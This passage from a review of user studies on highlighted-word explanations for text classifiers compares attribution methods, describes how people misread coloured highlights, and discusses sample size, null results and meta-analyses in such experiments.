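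One email from the atheism newsgroup shows why. The highlighted words included "thank", "discussions" and "seminary", all of which were more common in the Christianity group. The network predicted Christianity with high confidence, and deleting a few of these words changed its prediction, so the automatic score was good. But most workers didn't know about these word frequencies and guessed atheism.

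The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline. The network was right about 62% of the reviews and 69% of the posts in the test, so a worker who ignored the highlights and gave each text its correct label would have scored the same. With the best method for posts, workers scored only 10 points higher. Workers with random highlights scored below the baseline on both reviews and posts, which suggests that many were judging from the coloured words instead of reading the text. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a simple improvement from research on images, choosing examples so that the model is right exactly half the time, which sets the baseline at 50%.

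Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment shows how much a ranking of methods depends on the task. It compared nine methods, including two random baselines, and had 488 participants. The table gives scores for four of the methods, first on product reviews and then on scientific abstracts. The "decision trees" method imitates part of the network with a series of yes-or-no rules.

| Method | Choosing the better of two models | Guessing the model's label | Finding the correct label when the model was unsure |
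|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Decision trees, phrases | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

LIME led at conveying the model's label but lost that lead when people had to find the correct label themselves. On abstracts, relevance propagation scored highest at that task, but its lead over LIME was not statistically significant. If the lead is real, one reason may be that LIME highlighted convincing words for both the right and the wrong label, which left people undecided. Relevance propagation usually highlighted unconvincing words for wrong labels, so the evidence for the correct one stood out.

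Choosing between two models produced the weakest results of any task. On product reviews, no method was significantly better than random, and people agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. Testers can't assume that a method that conveys labels well will also help people spot a bad model.

### Seven methods and 800 workers

Lu and colleagues tested how well people could label a text from the chosen words alone. Workers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of a film review or news story in their original positions, with a dot in place of each remaining word. They then guessed the text's label or answered "I don't know". Five workers judged each version, which counted as correct if the right label got more votes than any other answer. One set of 400 workers judged texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, and another 400 judged texts it had got wrong.

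The table gives unweighted averages over the five word counts. The published scores give more weight to short lists but rank the methods in nearly the same order.

| Words chosen by | Reviews, model right | Reviews, model wrong | News, model right | News, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82% | 33% | 81% | 37% |
| Plain gradient | 79% | 38% | 73% | 24% |
| Attention, all layers | 78% | 31% | 76% | 24% |
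| Attention, last layer | 67% | 31% | 73% | 23% |
| DeepLIFT | 54% | 33% | 68% | 25% |
| Gradient times input | 52% | 34% | 71% | 25% |
| Random | 43% | 39% | 65% | 22% |
| LIME | 39% | 30% | 64% | 22% |

Integrated gradients came first on both kinds of text. LIME, DeepLIFT and gradient times input were not significantly better than random words. Without a random group, researchers could have ranked these three methods without noticing this.

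Workers shown words chosen by integrated gradients picked the correct label for 82% of the reviews the model got right, but only 33% of those it got wrong. With random words, accuracy fell only from 43% to 39%, so the difficulty of the misclassified reviews doesn't explain most of the drop with integrated gradients. The words that conveyed the model's right answers also conveyed its wrong ones, or at least kept people from finding the right ones, which Bhan and colleagues' design could not show. On news, integrated gradients did better than random words even when the model was wrong, perhaps because some of its words pointed to the correct topic.

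LIME's last place is surprising because it did well in both earlier experiments. The most likely explanation is that the teams ran it differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 altered copies per text, and Nguyen's results improved a lot when the number of copies rose from 500 to 5,000. Lu and colleagues used their software's default settings, which may have produced too few copies for reviews of up to 256 tokens. Since rankings depend on these settings, readers need to know them as well as the method's name.

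Lu and colleagues also point out that LIME came first on two automatic measures based on keeping or deleting words, but last with people. Those automatic scores came from earlier research, which may have run LIME differently. Nguyen's comparison is fairer because its automatic scores and workers' guesses were based on the same explanations.

The ranking also changed with the number of words shown. On news stories that the model got right, LIME came last with 5 words (33%) and first with 30 (82%), though even random words reached 77% with 30. Extra words sometimes made workers' answers worse. With integrated gradients, workers labelled 28 reviews correctly from a short list but got them wrong or couldn't decide from a longer one. In one negative review, "problem" and "ruins" were enough for workers to answer correctly, but they no longer did when the list grew to 20 words. Testers should fix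 the number of words before collecting data, or test several numbers and report all the results.

### What people prefer and how well they do

Asking people which explanation they like takes much less work than measuring their decisions, but the two can favour different methods. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, 2024) compared highlights made by people with highlights from two machine methods. To keep participants from favouring human work, they told everyone that an AI had produced all the answers and explanations, and revealed the truth afterwards. They also limited the machine highlights to 15 words, because the human highlights averaged 14.6 words.

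Participants read a question, a short passage and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each person judged eight answers, and half of those were wrong. Nine groups of 15 or 16 people took part, and five of the groups are relevant to highlights:

| Highlights on the passage | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| Relevance propagation | 73% |
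| Made by people | 72% |
| Only the answer itself | 72% |

People rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale and finished faster with them, but the group with integrated gradients made the most correct judgements. The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.28), and the groups were too small to rank the methods by accuracy. Still, there was no sign that the highlights people rated much more helpful led to better decisions. Similarly, among the groups that read written explanations, people who saw sentences taken from the passage trusted the AI significantly more than people who saw explanations by ChatGPT, but both groups got 81 of 120 judgements right.

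The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the human highlights for wrong answers came from people who had misunderstood the question. Their wrong answers could differ from the model's and may have been easier or harder to reject.

Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more did worse, with a correlation of −0.38. Pafla and colleagues see this as a sign that convincing explanations lead people to accept mistakes. The study's design also partly explains the result. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones, so nearly all the differences in their scores came from how many wrong answers they rejected, which favored suspicious participants. If the model had been right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would mostly have led people to reject right answers, and the correlation could easily have been positive.

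Pafla and colleagues suggest that people like a highlight when it marks the words they would have marked themselves. Before the experiment, they noticed that they were pleased with machine highlights that matched their expectations and frustrated by the others. Hiding a method's name can't remove this bias, because it comes from the highlighted words themselves. People's preferences therefore measure how plausible a highlight seems, and a plausible highlight can still support a wrong answer.

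Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 still rely on preference. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that lets people group words before SHAP scores them. Four experts compared ten sets of three explanations and picked the most helpful in each set. They chose explanations made with the tool 64% of the time, and those from two automatic methods 28% and 8% of the time. But the experts had just watched a video about the tool, and groupings made by people are easy to recognise. The sets also included no random explanation, and nobody had to use the chosen explanation to make a decision. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) used a similar measure for data in tables, asking people which of two explanations they understood better.

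*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the human raters with a language model, which scored explanations for qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. But the prompt named the method behind each explanation, so the ratings may partly reflect what the model had learned about SHAP or LIME in training. Removing the names would be easy, and swapping them would show how much they affect the ratings. With either change, the ratings still wouldn't show whether the explanations improve people's decisions. Also, neither a language model nor a person can tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful.

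### From a ranking to a working tool

A blinded ranking based on performance is good evidence for choosing between methods on the same task, with a similar model and similar people. It is most useful for narrowing a long list. A team with seven candidates could run a short test like Lu and colleagues', drop every method that does no better than random words, and test the best one or two in a larger experiment with the full text and real labellers.

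The larger experiment is necessary because even the best method may be no better than showing no highlights. Bansal and colleagues used a similar two-stage process. To choose an explainer, they first had human judges compare several combinations of a model and an explanation method, and the judges consistently ranked RoBERTa with LIME highest. Yet in the main experiment, that combination did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the model's answer and confidence. Highlights picked by a researcher did not significantly improve it either, although 53% of participants found them useful on beer reviews, compared with 38% for LIME's version of the same display.

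The first stage measured which methods judges preferred, so it could not have predicted this result. Measuring performance would have been a better way to filter the methods, as long as the test included cases where the model was wrong. Without those cases, the first stage would favour the methods that best convey the model's answer, and those may be the hardest to resist when the answer is wrong.

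Faithfulness needs a separate test, which doesn't require participants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a meaningless word that always appears with one label. They confirm that the trained model relies on the shortcut and then check whether each method gives it one of the highest scores. People would probably dislike a highlight on a meaningless word, so a method that correctly highlighted it would score lower in a preference test.

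## How people misread highlighted words

Readers can misjudge what a highlight's colour means even when the score behind it is faithful. Suppose a classifier rates "The room was not clean" as negative and gives "not" and "clean" equal scores, so both get the same shade of red. A reader might still think "clean" mattered more, because it is longer and sounds like praise. If labellers then do no better with highlights than without them, a tester might blame the scoring method when the problem is how the scores are displayed.

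### Rating words that were already shaded

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people read this kind of shading. Fifty crowd workers saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded red according to its supposed influence on a model that classified the reviews as positive or not. For one word in each sentence, workers rated how important it had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading already showed that importance, so ideally nothing else about the word would have affected the ratings.

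The shades were random and differed between workers, so dark red fell on long and short words alike. This let the researchers separate the effect of shading from those of other word properties, such as length. They collected 7,500 ratings and fitted a statistical model that allowed for some workers giving higher ratings than others.

Shading had by far the largest effect, but five other factors also mattered:

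- **Word length:** ratings rose up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, probably because people mixed in their own view of what mattered.
- **Rank:** the same shade counted for less when other words in the sentence were darker.
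- **Time:** ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

One worker rated the importance of a full stop highlighted in red after "Room was amazing" as only 3, because they could not see why a full stop would be important. A model can rely on punctuation, so this worker was substituting their own judgment for what the highlighting showed.

These effects were small compared with the effect of colour. On the statistical model's scale, where one rating step is about 2 units wide, going from no colour to full red moved ratings by at least 10 units, or about five steps. Judging by the published curves, each of the other factors moved them by roughly half a step at most. People are therefore unlikely to confuse a dark word with a pale one because of its length, but they could misjudge words with similar shades, especially when several factors work in the same direction. Readers may underrate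 "not", for example, because it is short and expresses little sentiment by itself, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

In a second study, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that a model had supposedly fact-checked. Word length, sentence length and time affected ratings again, but rank did not. Words in capitals got ratings about one step higher than lower-case words, though this estimate is very uncertain. A third study, with 60 new workers, used real scores from integrated gradients. Word length, rank and how common the word was all affected ratings. Only word length significantly distorted ratings in all three studies.

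### Bar charts and corrected colours

The third study also tested two alternatives to ordinary shading, and each worker saw 50 sentences with each display. One alternative was a bar chart in a separate area from the text, where long words took up no more space than short ones. The other corrected the colours, using the statistical model from the first study to estimate how much a word's properties would distort its apparent importance:

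$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *u* is the predicted importance rating, *s* is the shade, *x* describes the word and its sentence, and *x*<sub>ref</sub> describes a fixed reference word. The program lightens the word if *b* is positive, because people will probably overrate it, and darkens it if *b* is negative. The program goes through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's shade changes the rank of the others.

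The table shows which factors still had a significant effect on ratings with each display.

| Factor | Ordinary shading | Bar chart | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | No | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | No | No | Yes |
| Rank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
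| Capital letters | No | No | Yes |

Bars eliminated the effect of word length, leaving an almost flat curve. They did not eliminate the effect of rank, though Schuff and colleagues had expected them to, because readers can compare a bar with a fixed top and bottom. Bars lowered ratings overall by about 0.4 of a step.

Colour correction did worse. Time had no significant effect even with ordinary shading in this study (p = 0.26), so there was little for the correction to remove, although the researchers count the removal of the time effect as a success. The effect of word length changed shape but remained, other distortions became significant, and ratings rose by about 0.7 of a step overall. In the published examples, the correction had removed 76% to 100% of the *predicted* distortion. The prediction was evidently a poor guide to what people would see, so testers should try any adjusted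 display on people.

### Neighbouring words

A word's apparent importance also depends on the words next to it. In "New York", for instance, the shade of "New" might change how important "York" looks. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports two experiments using the same rating question and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. The first used random shades and analysed ratings from 64 people. The second used SHAP scores for a real model and had 36 participants.

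The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and often occurred together. In the first experiment, the word to the left of a rated word affected its rating whether or not the two formed a phrase. A darker left neighbour made a moderately shaded word seem more important if they formed a phrase. If they didn't, a darker neighbour on either side made the word seem less important, presumably by contrast.

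| Neighbour | Random shades (64 people) | SHAP scores (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | p = 0.038 | p = 0.49 |
| Left, no phrase | p = 0.002 | p = 0.37 |
| Right, same phrase | p = 0.578 | p = 0.01 |
| Right, no phrase | p = 0.049 | p = 0.06 |

In both experiments, neighbouring words affected how people read a word's shading, but the results differed on which neighbours had an effect. In the first, every kind of neighbour had a significant effect except a right neighbour in the same phrase, which was the only kind with a significant effect in the second. The researchers suggest that the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, while random shades do not. The second experiment was also smaller, and several of the p-values are close to 0.05. The results give good reason to suspect that people misread word-by-word shading, but they are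 too inconsistent to support a rule for correcting it.

Participants in these studies didn't have to label a text or judge an answer, so the results show that people misread shading, but not how many wrong decisions this causes.

### Choosing a display

Someone building a test has to make several choices about the display, but experiments have compared only some of the options by their effect on decisions. A dash means none of these experiments compared the options.

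| Choice | Effect on decisions | Effect on perception or preference |
|---|---|---|
| One colour or graded shades | Lai and Tan: no significant difference | Schuff and colleagues: people judge shades relative to each other |
| One colour for all words or a different colour for each label | Lai and colleagues: higher accuracy with two colours, perhaps through leakage | – |
| Evidence for one label or both | Bansal and colleagues: no significant difference | – |
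| Number of words | Shen and colleagues (2022): too few words were no better than random ones, with the rest of the text hidden | – |
| Single words or phrases | Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni: random phrases did slightly better than some methods' single words, with the rest hidden | Do and colleagues (2025): people preferred phrases |
| Shading or bars | – | Schuff and colleagues: bars removed the effect of word length |
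| Colour everything or only doubtful parts | – | Do and colleagues: people preferred everything coloured |
| How to explain unmarked text | – | – |

A single shade is a sensible default, since graded shades give people more to misread and have not improved decisions. If a test does use graded shades, the same shade should mean the same score in every text. Otherwise the highest-scoring word in each text will be dark red, even where no word had much influence. In the SHAP experiment on neighbouring words, the highest score was only 0.405, so the researchers stretched the colour scale, but used the same scale for every sentence.

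Highlighting whole phrases suits texts whose meaning depends on combinations of words. With one highlight over "not clean", readers don't have to combine two separate shades. The best evidence that people like highlighted phrases comes from *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with a total of 208 people. In the first, 104 IBM employees saw a question about Beyoncé's films, a source text and an answer that was about half wrong. Colours from red to green showed how well each part of the answer matched the source.

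Participants preferred the version with every phrase coloured, and found the answer easier to check with it than with no colours. Showing the scores also raised their trust, although half of the answer was wrong. Participants did not have to find the errors, and the researchers had assigned the scores by hand, so the results don't reflect the mistakes a real tool would make. The researchers also point out that a red-to-green scale is a poor choice for colour-blind users.

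In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how many words people need to identify a review's label. They showed crowd workers between 10% and 50% of the words in 100 film reviews and hid the rest. When workers saw 10% of the words, they identified the label 61% of the time if a model had chosen the words and 63% if the words were random. Each group made about 585 judgements, so that difference could easily be chance. When workers saw 40% of the words, F1 scores were about 0.80 for the model's words and 0.70 for random ones, and showing more words improved the scores little.

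This doesn't mean a tool should highlight 40% of a text, because labellers can normally read the words around a highlight, and colouring nearly half the text saves them little reading. The experiment also included only reviews the model had classified correctly.

Showing evidence for both labels gives a more balanced picture, but no good evidence shows that it improves accuracy. If a display marks evidence for only one label, the instructions need to explain what unmarked text means, because people overlooked more toxicity when nothing was highlighted. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, some workers also treated very pale words differently from words that looked uncoloured, although the scores did not support that distinction. The instructions could read, "Words without colour had little influence on the model. They may still matter for your decision." Instructions for doubt highlights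 could include a warning that uncoloured text may contain errors.

### A short comprehension check

A few questions before the main task can show whether people understand the display. The tester could colour some practice sentences arbitrarily and ask which of two words influenced the model more. One sentence might have a dark "not" beside a pale "disappointing". People who pick "disappointing" are probably judging the words themselves instead of the colours. Another sentence might have a dark full stop, and a third might have no colour at all. The tester could also ask whether a highlight means that the model's answer is correct.

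Everyone should take this check before the tester assigns them to groups. If only the highlight group took it and the tester removed those who failed, the people left would be more careful readers than the unaided group, and highlights would seem more helpful than they are. Arbitrary colours keep the check from teaching the unaided group which words the model uses.

A short check won't remove every distortion. In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, ratings were still rising after 150 sentences, and in the German study they levelled off only about halfway through. Randomising the order of texts at least keeps this drift from favouring particular texts. If most people passed the check but highlights still fail to improve decisions, misunderstanding of the display is a less likely cause, and the tester can look more closely at the highlighted words or the task.

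### Words that people mark themselves

The words people mark as reasons for a label depend on how the researcher collects them, so these human rationales don't settle which words a tool should highlight. In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 people labelled the same ten film reviews, and nearly all of them also marked the words that supported their label. They almost always agreed on the label, but their chance-corrected agreement on the words was only about 0.3.

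The typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words across six versions of the instructions, so the instructions made little difference. The interface mattered much more. The three groups below had similar instructions and 18 people each.

| Interface and task | Words marked (median) | People who marked all of "worst movie I have seen" |
|---|---|---|
| Drag across words, mark "words and phrases" | 14.2% | 9 of 18 |
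| Click each word, mark "words and phrases" | 5.7% | 3 of 18 |
| Click each word, mark "words" | 4.5% | 1 of 18 |

All 54 people marked "worst", so they agreed on the strongest evidence, but they disagreed on how much context to include with it. The reviews averaged 225 words, so the typical person marked about 32 words per review when dragging and 10 when clicking single words. That difference is large enough to distort a comparison of explanation methods. A method that highlights ten words could reach a perfect F1 score against the shorter rationale, but at most 0.48 against the longer one, even if the longer one included all ten words.

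Chiang and Lee found a similar problem. Some explanation methods matched human rationales better when annotators had followed particular instructions. Including examples or a precise definition in the instructions made a clear difference, but minor changes of wording again did not.

Using more annotators reduces random disagreement. When Sullivan and colleagues compared sets of three people who had followed different instructions, the correlation between their marked words was about 0.6. With 18 people per set, it rose above 0.9. Even with 18 people, the correlation between the dragging group and the two clicking groups was only 0.76 to 0.84, because a larger sample cannot remove the effect of the interface. A tester who uses human rationales should therefore collect them in the form the tool will display, and report the instructions and interface along with the results.

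## Sample size, null results and pooled evidence

Many experiments on highlights report "no significant difference" in accuracy, which usually means that the p-value was above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one in the data if highlights made no difference. When it is above 0.05, chance alone could plausibly have produced the gap, but a useful effect could have produced it too, so readers are wrong to conclude, as they often do, that highlights had no effect.

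Suppose 20 people with highlights average 76% correct and 20 without them average 72%, with a standard deviation of 11 points in each group. The difference is not significant (p = 0.26). Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data at the 5% level, runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether highlights help or hurt.

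In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that an AI's prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but they found "no conclusive evidence" that adding an explanation had a meaningful effect. Carton and colleagues made a less cautious claim in the title of their toxicity study, that explanations "don't help". Whether their data justify that claim depends on how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

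### How many people a test needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of producing a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Carton and colleagues ran simulations based on a pilot study and chose 80 people per group, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in accuracy. Pilot participants were right about half the time, so a 5-point increase would have meant about 10% more correct answers.

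A standard formula gives nearly the same answer. With *n* people in each of two groups and a standard deviation *s* between people's scores,

$$\text{smallest detectable difference} = 2.8 \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

Some of the spread in scores is luck. If a person has an even chance of being right on each of 48 comments, their score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 48), or about 0.072 (7.2 points). If scores varied only by luck, a study with 80 people per group could detect a difference of about 3 points. The planned difference was 5 points because some people are also better at the task than others. That figure corresponds to a total standard deviation of about 0.11 (11 points), which means that people's underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points.

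Recruiting more people therefore helps more than giving each person more texts. Doubling the comments to 96 per person would have reduced the detectable difference from 5 points to only about 4.5, because extra comments reduce only the luck. Doubling the number of people instead would have reduced it to 3.5 points with the same total number of judgements.

Detecting small effects requires very large groups. The whole table assumes 80% power and the same spread as in the toxicity study's plan. The last column applies if highlights truly make no difference and the tester wants to show that any effect is smaller than the stated size.

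| Difference in accuracy | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80 | 90 |
| 3 points | 220 | 240 |
| 2 points | 500 | 550 |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 2,200 |

### What a null result rules out

The planned 5 points was the difference the toxicity experiment was likely to detect. A confidence interval shows which differences its results rule out, and calculating one requires the spread of the actual scores. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), published later, lists standard deviations of 6.8 to 8.7 points for the groups that saw the prediction with highlights. For the group that saw only the prediction, it lists 4.8, which looks too low. Schemmer and colleagues divided this group of 80 among three comparisons, counting it as 27 people each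 time, and they seem to have also used 27 when converting a standard error into a standard deviation. Using 80 gives a standard deviation of 8.3.

With that correction, adding full highlights to the prediction changed accuracy by −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 2.3. A 5-point gain is therefore very unlikely, at least for these comments and this model. A 2-point gain is still possible, which would mean 200 more correct decisions on 10,000 comments. These results would support a title saying that highlights "don't help much."

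In the same experiment, highlights without a prediction lowered accuracy by 3 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Assuming a similar spread, the interval would run from a loss of about 6 points to roughly no change. This is weak evidence of harm, and it makes a sizeable benefit unlikely.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the tester chooses a limit, such as 3 points in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out a loss of 3 points or more, and another does the same for a gain. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the tester can call the two screens equivalent within that limit. This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3.

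Carton and colleagues did not run an equivalence test. Their 90% interval would be about −2.1 to 1.9, which passes with a limit of 3 points and narrowly fails with a limit of 2. Researchers need to set the limit before they see the interval, because otherwise they can pick one that gives the answer they want. The limit should depend on the resources the highlights require and the harm a mistake would do.

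Because gains and losses can cancel out, a tester also needs separate intervals for the model's right and wrong answers. These will be wider than the overall interval, especially for wrong answers, because a good model gives few of them.

### Errors that make results look too certain

The most common way to overstate certainty is to treat every judgement as independent. Each group in the toxicity experiment made 3,840 judgements, but they came from only 80 people, and a person who is good at the task tends to be right on many comments. If accuracy varied between people as much as the plan assumed, an analysis that ignored this would underestimate the standard error by about a third. A test that should produce a false positive 5% of the time would then produce one about 20% of the time. Schmidt and Biessmann's accuracy test had this weakness. A simple remedy is to calculate one score per person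 and compare those scores.

The choice of texts causes a similar problem. Highlights may help on one review and mislead on another, so the average effect depends on which reviews the tester chose. If the effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of 50 texts alone would give the average a standard error of 2.1 points, however many people take part. With only eight texts that the model got wrong, as in each of Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, it would be 5.3 points. A statistical model that allows for differences between people and between texts, including differences in how much highlights help on each text, deals with both problems. Without one, the result applies only to the texts in the experiment.

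Multiple comparisons produce false positives even when each test is sound. Carton and colleagues made five comparisons on five outcomes, or 25 tests. If highlights and predictions had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 72% chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th one with 0.05 × *k*/25. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, so naming one main outcome in advance is better than testing everything.

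One-sided tests check for a change in only one direction, which turns a two-sided p-value of 0.08 into 0.04. They make sense when a change in the other direction would lead to the same decision as no change. Highlights can do harm, and a tester should want to detect it, so two-sided tests are safer.

Removing participants after seeing their results is also risky because it can hide harm. If highlights badly mislead a few people, those people will have the lowest scores, and a rule that excludes low scorers will remove them. Carton and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by excluding low scorers only in a second analysis, which left out anyone whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations below their group's average.

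### When more people quit one group than the other

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they stay comparable only if similar people finish in each group. The uneven take-up in Ramírez and colleagues' experiment with longer tasks was a warning sign that its groups might not have been comparable.

In an invented example, an experimenter assigns 100 workers to a group that sees highlights and 100 to a group that doesn't. Half of each group are careful and would score 80%, and the other half are careless and would score 60%. Highlights don't affect anyone's accuracy, so both groups would average 70%. But the coloured text looks like hard work, and 25 of the careless workers in the highlight group quit. The remaining 75 average 73.3%, so highlights seem to have added 3.3 points.

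Dropout can also hide a benefit. Suppose highlights raise everyone's accuracy by 3.3 points, but 25 careful workers quit because the colours distract them. The remaining workers then average 70%, the same as the group without highlights.

A larger sample makes the wrong answer look more precise without fixing either problem. The experimenter can reduce dropout by having everyone practise first and assigning groups just before the main task. Comparing the practice scores of those who finished in each group will then show whether different kinds of people left. If many people still quit, the experimenter can calculate how much their missing scores could change the result. In the first example, if the 25 who left would have scored between 50% and 80%, the true effect is between −2.5 and 5 points.

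### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it can detect effects too small for any one of them to show. Four meta-analyses are relevant here. Schemmer and colleagues pooled experiments on explanations, as did Haag in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments on people working with AI of any kind, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI.

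All four report Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 to 11 points, a *g* of 0.1 is a difference of about one point.

| Meta-analysis | Size | Comparison | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 articles | Answer and explanation / answer | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
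| | | Answer and explanation / people alone | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | 27 articles | Answer and explanation / answer | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| | | Answer and explanation / people alone | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 papers | People with AI / people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| | | People with AI / the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers | People with AI / people alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
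| | | People with AI / the better of the two | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Only the comparisons with the answer alone isolate the effect of explanations, and they suggest that explanations add very little.

Haag provides the best estimate, based on 7,706 participants who did classification tasks in separate groups, with or without explanations. Given the spread in the toxicity study, an effect of 0.09 is 0.7 to 1 point of accuracy. One experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so experiments with groups of 80 or 100 would usually produce null results even if the effect is real.

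The effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on problems such as unclear random assignment, exclusions after assignment and selective reporting. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Feature attribution, the type of explanation that includes word highlights, had an effect of 0.11, but the differences between types were not significant.

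Effects can also differ greatly between tasks even when their average is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In the study by Alufaisan and Marusich, for example, the same kind of explanation had an effect of −0.55 when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and 0.28 when they predicted income.

The broader meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues are less informative about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, results did not differ significantly between studies with and without explanations. The researchers concluded that explanations have no impact on average and suggested studying other things, but a null result does not prove that there is no effect. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Neither result comes from randomly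 assigning explanations, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The 2026 analysis also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the larger gains it found could also come from persuasion.

In their 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). One of the pooled experiments used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it on bird photographs.

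### Whether the estimates apply to highlighted text

Only a small part of this evidence concerns highlighted text. Four of the nine articles in Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis used text, but only one of the four, the toxicity study, contributed to the comparison with the answer alone. It supplied three of the 11 effects in that comparison, all close to zero (−0.09, −0.02 and 0.01). Because the meta-analysis counted the model's confidence as an explanation, Bansal and colleagues' experiments contributed only to the comparison with people alone, and two of the 11 effects come from confidence scores rather than explanations in the usual sense.

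Schemmer and colleagues also report that AI help with explanations worked better on text (an effect of 0.72) than on tables of data (0.01). Both figures compare people who had this help with people working alone, so they don't show that highlighted words work better than other explanations.

At least five of the 27 articles in Haag used text, including experiments on offensive tweets and fake hotel reviews, but Haag gives no separate estimate for the text articles. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues includes at least two highlighting studies, one by Bansal and colleagues and one by Lai and colleagues. *AutoAnalysis* excludes simple classifiers, so it leaves out most of the older highlighting experiments.

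The inclusion rules also removed some of the most favourable results. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag both excluded experiments in which the same people saw several screens, to avoid carry-over between them. That is a good reason, but the rule excludes Qu and colleagues' film-genre experiment, in which highlights helped people reject wrong predictions, and Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment, which highlighted three words in yellow.

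A gain of about one point is still a sensible starting guess for highlights beside a classifier's answer, because it fits the individual experiments on text. It isn't a forecast for any particular tool. It also doesn't apply to highlights shown without an answer, to decision time, or to highlights that mark doubtful words in a language model's text, which none of the four meta-analyses estimated separately.

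### A checklist for judging a claim that highlights help

1. Did the comparison group see everything except the highlights, including the model's answer and confidence if the highlight group saw them?
2. If the answer was hidden, could people guess it from the highlighted words or colours?
3. Are there separate results for the model's right and wrong answers?
4. Would the model have done better alone?
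5. How many more decisions per 100 were correct, and what is the confidence interval?
6. Does the analysis allow for differences between people and between texts?
7. How many people started, finished and were excluded in each group, and who set the exclusion rules before seeing the data?
8. How many outcomes and comparisons did the researchers test, and which one did they name in advance?
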